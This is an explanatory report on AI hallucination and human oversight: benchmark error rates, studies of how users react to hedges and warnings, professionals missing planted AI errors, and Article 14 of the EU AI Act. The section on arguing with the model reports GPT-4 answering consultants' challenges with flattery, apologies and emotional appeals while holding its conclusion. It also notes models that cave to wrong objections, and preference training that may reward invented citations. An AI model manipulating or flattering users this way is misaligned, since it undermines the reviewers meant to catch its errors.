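A rater who counted references without looking them up would therefore reward invented ones. Naboulsi's answer to whether this happened is "possibly, but not proven". The increase was no greater on the questions where he had expected invention to be most likely, and the trained models may just have been better at following an instruction to cite something.

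Training on preferences can also reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. After this training, a model may make fewer mistakes but give readers fewer clues to those that remain. Raters also like answers that agree with them, a further complication discussed in the section on human raters.

### The leading models in late 2026

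Some tests now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer and none for abstaining.

The top scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33 by spring 2026 and GPT-6 Astra first with 44 a few months later. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the October revision removed questions that had become too easy.

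A model's net score and accuracy together show how often it was wrong. The table gives this figure for the most accurate model at three points in 2026.

| Most accurate model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (before the October revision) | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
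| Claude Fable 5.2 (after it) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 37% to 12%, while the share of questions that the model declined or answered only in part rose by three points. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting more answers right, not from abstaining more often. When Claude Fable 5.2 does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it declines or answers in part. Of the questions it answers, it gets about 13% wrong.

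Current calibration figures are harder to find. The net score depends only on whether a model answered and whether it was right, so it does not measure calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, but no model at that time got even 30% of the questions right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, calls it the best Claude yet on nearly every measure of honesty. This comparison with earlier Claude models does not show how far a user can rely on the model's stated confidence.

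The last column of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. A model with a low rate usually abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, but it may not be able to answer many questions. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that has learned some must determine whether it has learned enough.

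Which model is best therefore depends on how much harm an error does. Gemini 4 Carbon is outside the top three on net score, so it gets at most about two-thirds of the questions right. If it got 60% right, then at a hallucination rate of 4% it would get 1.6% of all questions wrong and have a net score of 58, well behind Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Gemini would lead by 55 to 43. If each subtracted 9 points, Gemini would still score 46, while Claude would score −29, and its user would do better to ignore every answer.

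## What users do when they are shown a model's uncertainty

A model's net benchmark score matters less to readers than whether they can see which answers are doubtful and how they respond to those answers. Researchers can calculate a model's confidence from its word probabilities, but most chatbot replies leave it out, so readers have to infer it from the wording.

### What readers infer from the wording

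In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge whether a model's answer is right. Each of the 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some groups got exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence in each answer but did not show it to participants.

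With ordinary explanations, readers' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These correspond to d′ values of about 0.3 for readers and 1.0 for the models. The models' probabilities therefore contained fairly useful information about when they might be wrong, but most of it did not reach readers.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions.

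In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure the answer is", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the opening expressed more certainty. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

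Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had assigned the wording at random, so they analyzed only the ratings where it happened to match. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because nobody used a system with consistently matched wording, the study can't show whether people would learn to use that wording or stop noticing it.

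Matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Small changes in wording may greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be chance, though the gap between 4% and 88% is too large for that.

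### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedges on people who could check the AI's answers. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

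People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right, those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%, and those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not reliably different from either. A fourth group, which had no AI, did best, with 74.2%. They also took less time, 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for people who saw unhedged answers. In the group without AI, 93% said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

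The next table breaks the results down by whether the AI was right, with d′ calculated from the published estimates. The breakdown was exploratory and its margins of error are wide.

| Answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 52% | 11% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
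| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 33% | 5% | 1.2 |

First-person hedges reduced overreliance, but people still accepted almost half of the wrong answers that carried one. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People could not use the hedges to identify wrong answers, and the hedges could only make them more cautious. Within the first-person group, d′ (a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones) was the same for hedged and unhedged answers, as one would expect if a hedge changes only the threshold for rejecting an answer. The group's d′ was still higher than that of people who saw no hedges, perhaps because seeing occasional hedges led the first-person group to check more answers.

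Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Accuracy across the groups supports this, but not every comparison does. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones, a reliable difference. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 80% to 73%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' explanations suggest one reason the two forms might differ. People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the evidence conflicted or the question was hard, while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limits (21% compared with 7%). A reader who thinks medicine has no clear answer may see little point in looking for one. A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid liability, which gives no reason to check a particular answer.

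### Labels of high and low confidence

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels instead of hedges. Its 184 participants first solved each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly. When the label was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the label was the wrong way round, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

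The study calls these two cases calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration usually describes a set of answers rather than a single one. Each participant saw eight puzzles where the label matched whether the AI was right, seven where it was reversed, and five with a medium label. Over the whole session, the high and low labels were almost no help in judging whether the AI was right, but people followed them anyway. The 20 points are what people gain when a label happens to be perfect, which no real model's labels would be. All participants also got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

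The published odds suggest that, when people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, roughly three in ten switched to the AI's answer if it was labelled high confidence, and one in eight if it was labelled low confidence. When people started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, a little over a third rejected its answer if it was labelled high confidence, and about six in seven if it was labelled low confidence. A low label on right advice therefore did more harm than a high label on wrong advice, at least on puzzles that most people could not solve alone.

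### Marking part of an answer

A single uncertainty label on a long answer does not show which of its claims is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared ways of marking uncertainty at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, nearly all graduates without medical jobs, answered eight medical questions much like those used by Kim and colleagues, again with an AI that was wrong on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score on each step, and a third saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A fourth group saw no marks.

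| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 48% | 17% | 0.9 | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 45% | 23% | 0.6 | 62% |
| Scores for reasoning steps | 48% | 18% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Shading on words | 43% | 11% | 1.0 | 65% |

None of the uncertainty displays reliably changed accuracy. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% without marks to 73%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured readers, who may take the rest of an answer as sound when they see only a few red words. Word probabilities also reflect choices of phrasing, not just doubt about facts. Some participants found the shading helpful, and others called it "visual noise".

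People who saw scores on the AI's reasoning steps checked its answers less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers see a risk that people use the scores instead of outside evidence. But the group with step scores searched on about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right, while the group without marks showed no reliable difference. People with step scores may have searched about as often as those without marks when the AI was wrong and less often when it was right, as they should with a good signal.

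People aimed their searches better but were no more accurate. The questions were hard to settle with a search, and one participant who was very confident and reported checking carefully got only half of them right. The researchers did not calibrate the models' scores, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to more accurate uncertainty marks.

### General warnings

The most common signal is the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath a chat window. It can't show which answers to check, and there is little evidence that it makes people more careful overall. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which a warning of this kind did not change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. They also review a study in which drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular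 false claims.

More detailed warnings can change attitudes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the standard warning with cards that each described a particular risk of using chatbots for health information and gave an example. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards written specifically about health lowered it further. Explaining how language models produce these errors had no reliable additional effect.

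The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. People who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge felt more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike effortful thinking felt less confident. The cards also shifted preferences from chatbots towards ordinary search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. The study measured only attitudes, so it is unknown whether reading the cards helps people catch more errors.

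Making a warning more prominent may not help much. In Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, a small study by a school student, 52 people rated short pieces of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner or with no disclaimer. Placement made no reliable difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But even with no disclaimer, people rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, so these ratings are a poor measure. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the advice more.

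### Errors people have already seen

People might learn more from watching a model fail than from reading that it can fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

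People bid less for the tool when it failed more often, but their bids fell by less than the change in its record would justify. If that record was a fair guide, one attempt was worth 45 cents with a 10% failure rate and 25 cents with a 50% rate, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Part of the gap may come from participants' doubts about their own ability to write a good prompt, which would make even a reliable tool worth less to them.

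Which diagrams the tool got wrong also made little difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple things is harder to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people kept a rough count of failures and paid less attention to their pattern. A rough count would help them decide how much to use a tool, but not which of its outputs to check. The experiment measured only willingness to use the tool, so we don't know whether people would have inspected its diagrams more closely.

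### What people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did.

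Recorded behaviour looks less careful than what people report. Kim and colleagues asked participants what they had based their answers on and logged their clicks. Participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have honestly counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant explained that if the title agreed with the AI's answer, they took the answer to be right.

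How much people check also depends on the setting. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no marks opened a link on 56% of questions. They had links and a search panel right beside each answer, and they knew they were in a study and had a question to answer. People using a chatbot at home may check less, particularly if they turned to it to save time. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that checking defeated the purpose of using AI, and one had checked at first but stopped after finding the answers reliable.

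How people choose what to check matters as much as how often they check. In the survey, 11% of respondents said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This works when the answer is absurd or the reader knows the subject well. It would not have helped Schwartz with *Varghese*, which looked to him like an ordinary case.

The survey also asked people to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. They disliked statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred instructions to check the results. Some wanted to know how to check quickly or which kinds of answer were most often wrong. Kelley and colleagues advise developers to give specific instructions instead of vague, repeated warnings. But a notice that people like may not work, and the same advice includes telling users that the product keeps improving, which could make them check less.

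### The cost of a badly aimed warning

Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, so extra caution did little harm. Most chatbots are right far more often. Suppose the model from the opening section, which gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, puts an impersonal hedge on a random half of its answers. If readers reacted as they did in the experiment, they would reject about 4 more wrong answers and 56 more right ones than they would without hedges. If the model hedged only the 200 answers in which it had less confidence, which include 40 of the 50 errors, the increases would be about 6 wrong answers and 19 right ones. First-person hedges seem to lead readers to reject fewer right answers, but the same arithmetic applies.

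Even well-aimed warnings may lose their effect over time. Of those 200 less confident answers, 160 are right, so a reader who checks them all will find nothing wrong four times out of five. This finds errors more often than checking answers at random, but it may not feel worthwhile. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether people would start to ignore such warnings, because none gave any participant more than 40 questions.

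Warnings on some answers could also make people trust errors in the other answers more. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers rejected 33% of the unhedged errors, the same as people who never saw a hedge, and those who saw first-person hedges rejected 44%. But participants answered only eight questions and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn what the absence of a hedge meant. One participant said that when the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was usually correct. If hedges marked most errors, such trust would usually be justified, but it would lead people to miss the few errors left unmarked.

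### Changing which answers get checked

In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The hedges were random, so the extra searches fell equally on right and wrong answers. If the hedges had instead marked the 200 less confident answers in the example, and people had searched at the same rates, they would have looked up about 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, in about 250 searches. Even then, the hedges would have had little effect on which answers people checked.

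If people looked up 90% of the marked answers and only 5% of the rest, they would check 73% of the wrong answers with about 220 searches. A useful signal therefore has to give people good reason to check the marked answers and to leave most answers unchecked. A disclaimer under every answer can't do that, and neither can hedging half of what the model writes.

The reader must also be able to find out whether a doubtful answer is right. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could only replace a doubtful answer with their own guess, and in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, many of those who searched did not find the right answer. Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, apparently because they make checking easier, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. These findings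 favour marking the doubtful claim and linking it to the passage that would confirm or refute it. None of the experiments described here tested that combination with marks that reliably separated right claims from wrong ones.

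## Professionals who review AI output, and the European law that relies on such review

Most people in the experiments so far had no training in the subjects they were judging. A professional reviewer knows the subject, has a duty to check and may have time set aside for it, so they ought to catch more errors. The European Union's AI Act relies on this assumption when it requires human oversight of AI systems in fields such as hiring, education and policing. Experiments with teachers, doctors and radiologists now give some idea of how well professionals oversee AI.

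### What Article 14 requires

The Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14, which applies only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief would not usually count as high-risk.

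The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
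- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

These points cover suspecting an error, interpreting the output and being free to act on it, but include much less about having a way to check a particular output. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or specify how much time they should have for each decision.

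Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the clause on automation bias requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not achieve much. The pilots who shut off an engine after a false alert insisted in interviews that they would not do so, and Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest effects of the measures they reviewed.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently rejected half of the false matches and 10% of the true ones, the pair would block three-quarters of the false matches and 19% of the true ones. But EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where many of these systems are likely to be used.

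Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, and evidence on whether its approach works has to come from elsewhere.

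### A mark that was too low

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. For about half of the teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8; for the rest, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

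| Mark on the exercise | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers were more inclined to let a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI. The published 22% increase in the gap is based on an estimated difference of 0.30 points, which adjusts for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The AI label made no reliable difference when marks were too generous.

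Under either label, teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too low, and less when it was too high, even though anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some may have thought that four correct answers out of five need not earn exactly 8, although the effect of the AI label held when the researchers moved the fair mark by a point in either direction. Teachers also had little reason to be careful, since their only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey. Because every teacher saw just one mark, which was always wrong, the experiment can't show how often they would have changed a correct one.

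In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the effect by saying that people take strictness as a sign of competence. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the human marker's ability above the AI's whether the mark was harsh or generous. The effect appeared strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

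### Noticing an error without correcting it

In the EduPanel study, 12 experienced raters rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues report that the raters caught more of the larger errors, rejecting 29% when the planted score was two points from the original on a five-point scale, 41% at three points and 55% at four. The raters caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. This difference is consistent with the Greek result, but it could be chance because there were only 26 planted errors.

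The raters seldom changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. They had already scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, so keeping their own was not necessarily a failure of oversight. A rater who had the right score and kept it, despite a wrong one from the AI, did what an overseer should do. Scoring first may have protected the raters by giving them a view of their own to compare with the AI's, but it also meant that the AI saved them no work.

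A doctor who starts from an AI's draft has no such protection. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes research by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors caught only a quarter to a third of them. epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. Roughly six of the 20 must therefore have edited a typical faulty draft but left the error in it, so an employer who treated edits as evidence of careful review would have been misled. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

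### Doctors and radiologists given wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

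Doctors who had the original advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice was altered in three cases. If the wrong advice lowered accuracy only in those three cases, the second group got about 62% of them right. They resisted or ignored the wrong advice more often than not, but still made nearly three fewer correct diagnoses per ten altered cases than the first group. Part of that difference may be because correct advice helped the first group, since no group worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below it.

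Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

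These effects are much larger than the one Qazi and colleagues found, perhaps because the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and so had reason to trust the system. Rating a mammogram also partly requires judging between neighbouring categories, so a suggestion can easily change the rating.

Medical training does not always help reviewers catch errors. DHInsights reports experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors did not notice. Their results were much like those of lay people in an earlier study.

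Qazi's group has since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning than the other doctors, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

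Kim and colleagues' hedges were random, while these lights drew on evidence from outside the model that gave the advice, which may be why the lights helped. The benefit could be smaller in ordinary use, because other models may detect deliberate errors more easily than those ChatGPT makes unprompted.

### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants questioned a recommendation.

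GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and promises to try harder, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One reply apologised for "the confusion" and then told the consultant that they had provided no financial data.

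Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because a model should defend a correct conclusion. The replies were harmful only if they talked consultants out of valid doubts, and Walsh gives no figure for how often that happened. The researchers also did not assign consultants to challenge GPT-4 more or less, so those who challenged it most may have been the ones who had received its most stubborn replies.

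Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but a study of one model and one task can't support so broad a claim. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is still sound. Some models back down when a user objects, even if the user is wrong. A model's reply to a challenge is therefore weak evidence unless it contains something the reviewer can verify, as Schwartz learned after asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

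### When errors become rare

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong in 4 of 18 patient messages, 12 of 50 mammograms and 3 of 6 diagnostic cases, far more often than a good model would be. People may catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer to find.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that the effect also occurs among trained radiologists and airport security staff and has proved hard to reduce.

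Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people required, so the average shift may be somewhat exaggerated.

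It can be sensible for a reviewer to raise the threshold for rejecting an answer as errors become rarer. The reviewer in the opening section has a d′ of 1.28 and treats missing an error as about eight times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if this reviewer adjusts the threshold correctly each time the model improves.

| Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected |
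|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 28 | 218 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 21 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

When the number of errors halves from 100 to 50, the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 28 to 25. When the model makes only 10 errors, the reviewer catches one. Users are still better off with the more accurate model, but the review now adds very little protection. Real reviewers may adjust less than this. The people in Wolfe's experiment apparently did, since they still found 70% of the rarest targets.

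There is much less evidence that the low prevalence effect occurs when people review AI output. Most studies of the effect that involve AI are about rare cancers, not rare AI errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that software that highlights suspicious areas of a mammogram reduces the effect when the software is accurate, but leads people to miss more cancers when it is inaccurate.

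*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared more and less reliable automated advisers. Overall, the adviser's reliability made no clear difference to how often people rejected its wrong advice. But among people who saw the more transparent version of the advice, those with the more reliable adviser rejected wrong advice less often. None of these experiments varied how often a language model was wrong while professionals reviewed its text.

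The effect could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they start to include borderline cases in a category as its members become rarer. People who review AI text seldom get immediate feedback, and judging whether a sentence is accurate may have more in common with sorting than with searching an image. They might therefore start to reject more correct answers as the model makes fewer errors.

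Employers could test this by planting known errors in the work that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became readier to report rare targets after a short burst of frequent ones with feedback. Planted errors might likewise make reviewers readier to report real errors, though they would then raise more false alarms too.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled medical images for signs that were sometimes common and sometimes rare. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the signs when only 10% of images contained them. Combining more people's judgements raised the miss rate, because a majority can't correct a mistake that most of its members make. Article 14's double check of biometric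 matches avoids this problem because one person can stop a match by refusing to confirm it.

### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

A reviewer can also do harm by overriding the AI when it is right, and this becomes more likely as models improve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve on that better performer when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people.

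In a trial with 50 American doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it missed most of its potential benefit. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, other recent work suggests that doctors may benefit more if they are first trained in AI or use it as part of a collaborative process.

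Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments. If both are based partly on the same shadow on a scan, treating them as independent counts that shadow twice.

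Radiologists gave the AI too little weight here and too much in the mammogram experiment, but both errors can come from an inability to tell good advice from bad. People who can't tell the difference will accept too many wrong answers from a system they trust and reject too many right ones from a system they don't. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, it is usually best to give each case to either a person or the AI, rather than to a person with AI assistance.

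The more accurate an AI is than the physician reviewing it, the more likely an override is to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of a set of hard cases correctly, a physician diagnoses 40% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI would be right in 48 and only the physician in 8. A physician who always replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own would lose six correct diagnoses for each one gained. If the physician were right in 60% of the cases, they would still lose between two and three for each one gained.

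Reviewing a diagnosis differs from making one, because a physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that a test result rules it out. Doctors may also have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that such information improved radiologists' performance, but AI predictions did not.

### Should the law still require human oversight?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they have two faults. First, people are largely unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe to use and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto the human overseers. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before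 the public reviews and approves the plan.

The experiments partly support the first criticism. Professionals caught a quarter to a half of the errors in patient messages and video scores, and the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial seem to have reached the right diagnosis in most of the altered cases. Such review is far from reliable, but better than no review. Sterz and colleagues also describe the research as mixed and cite examples of operators who identified a system's errors.

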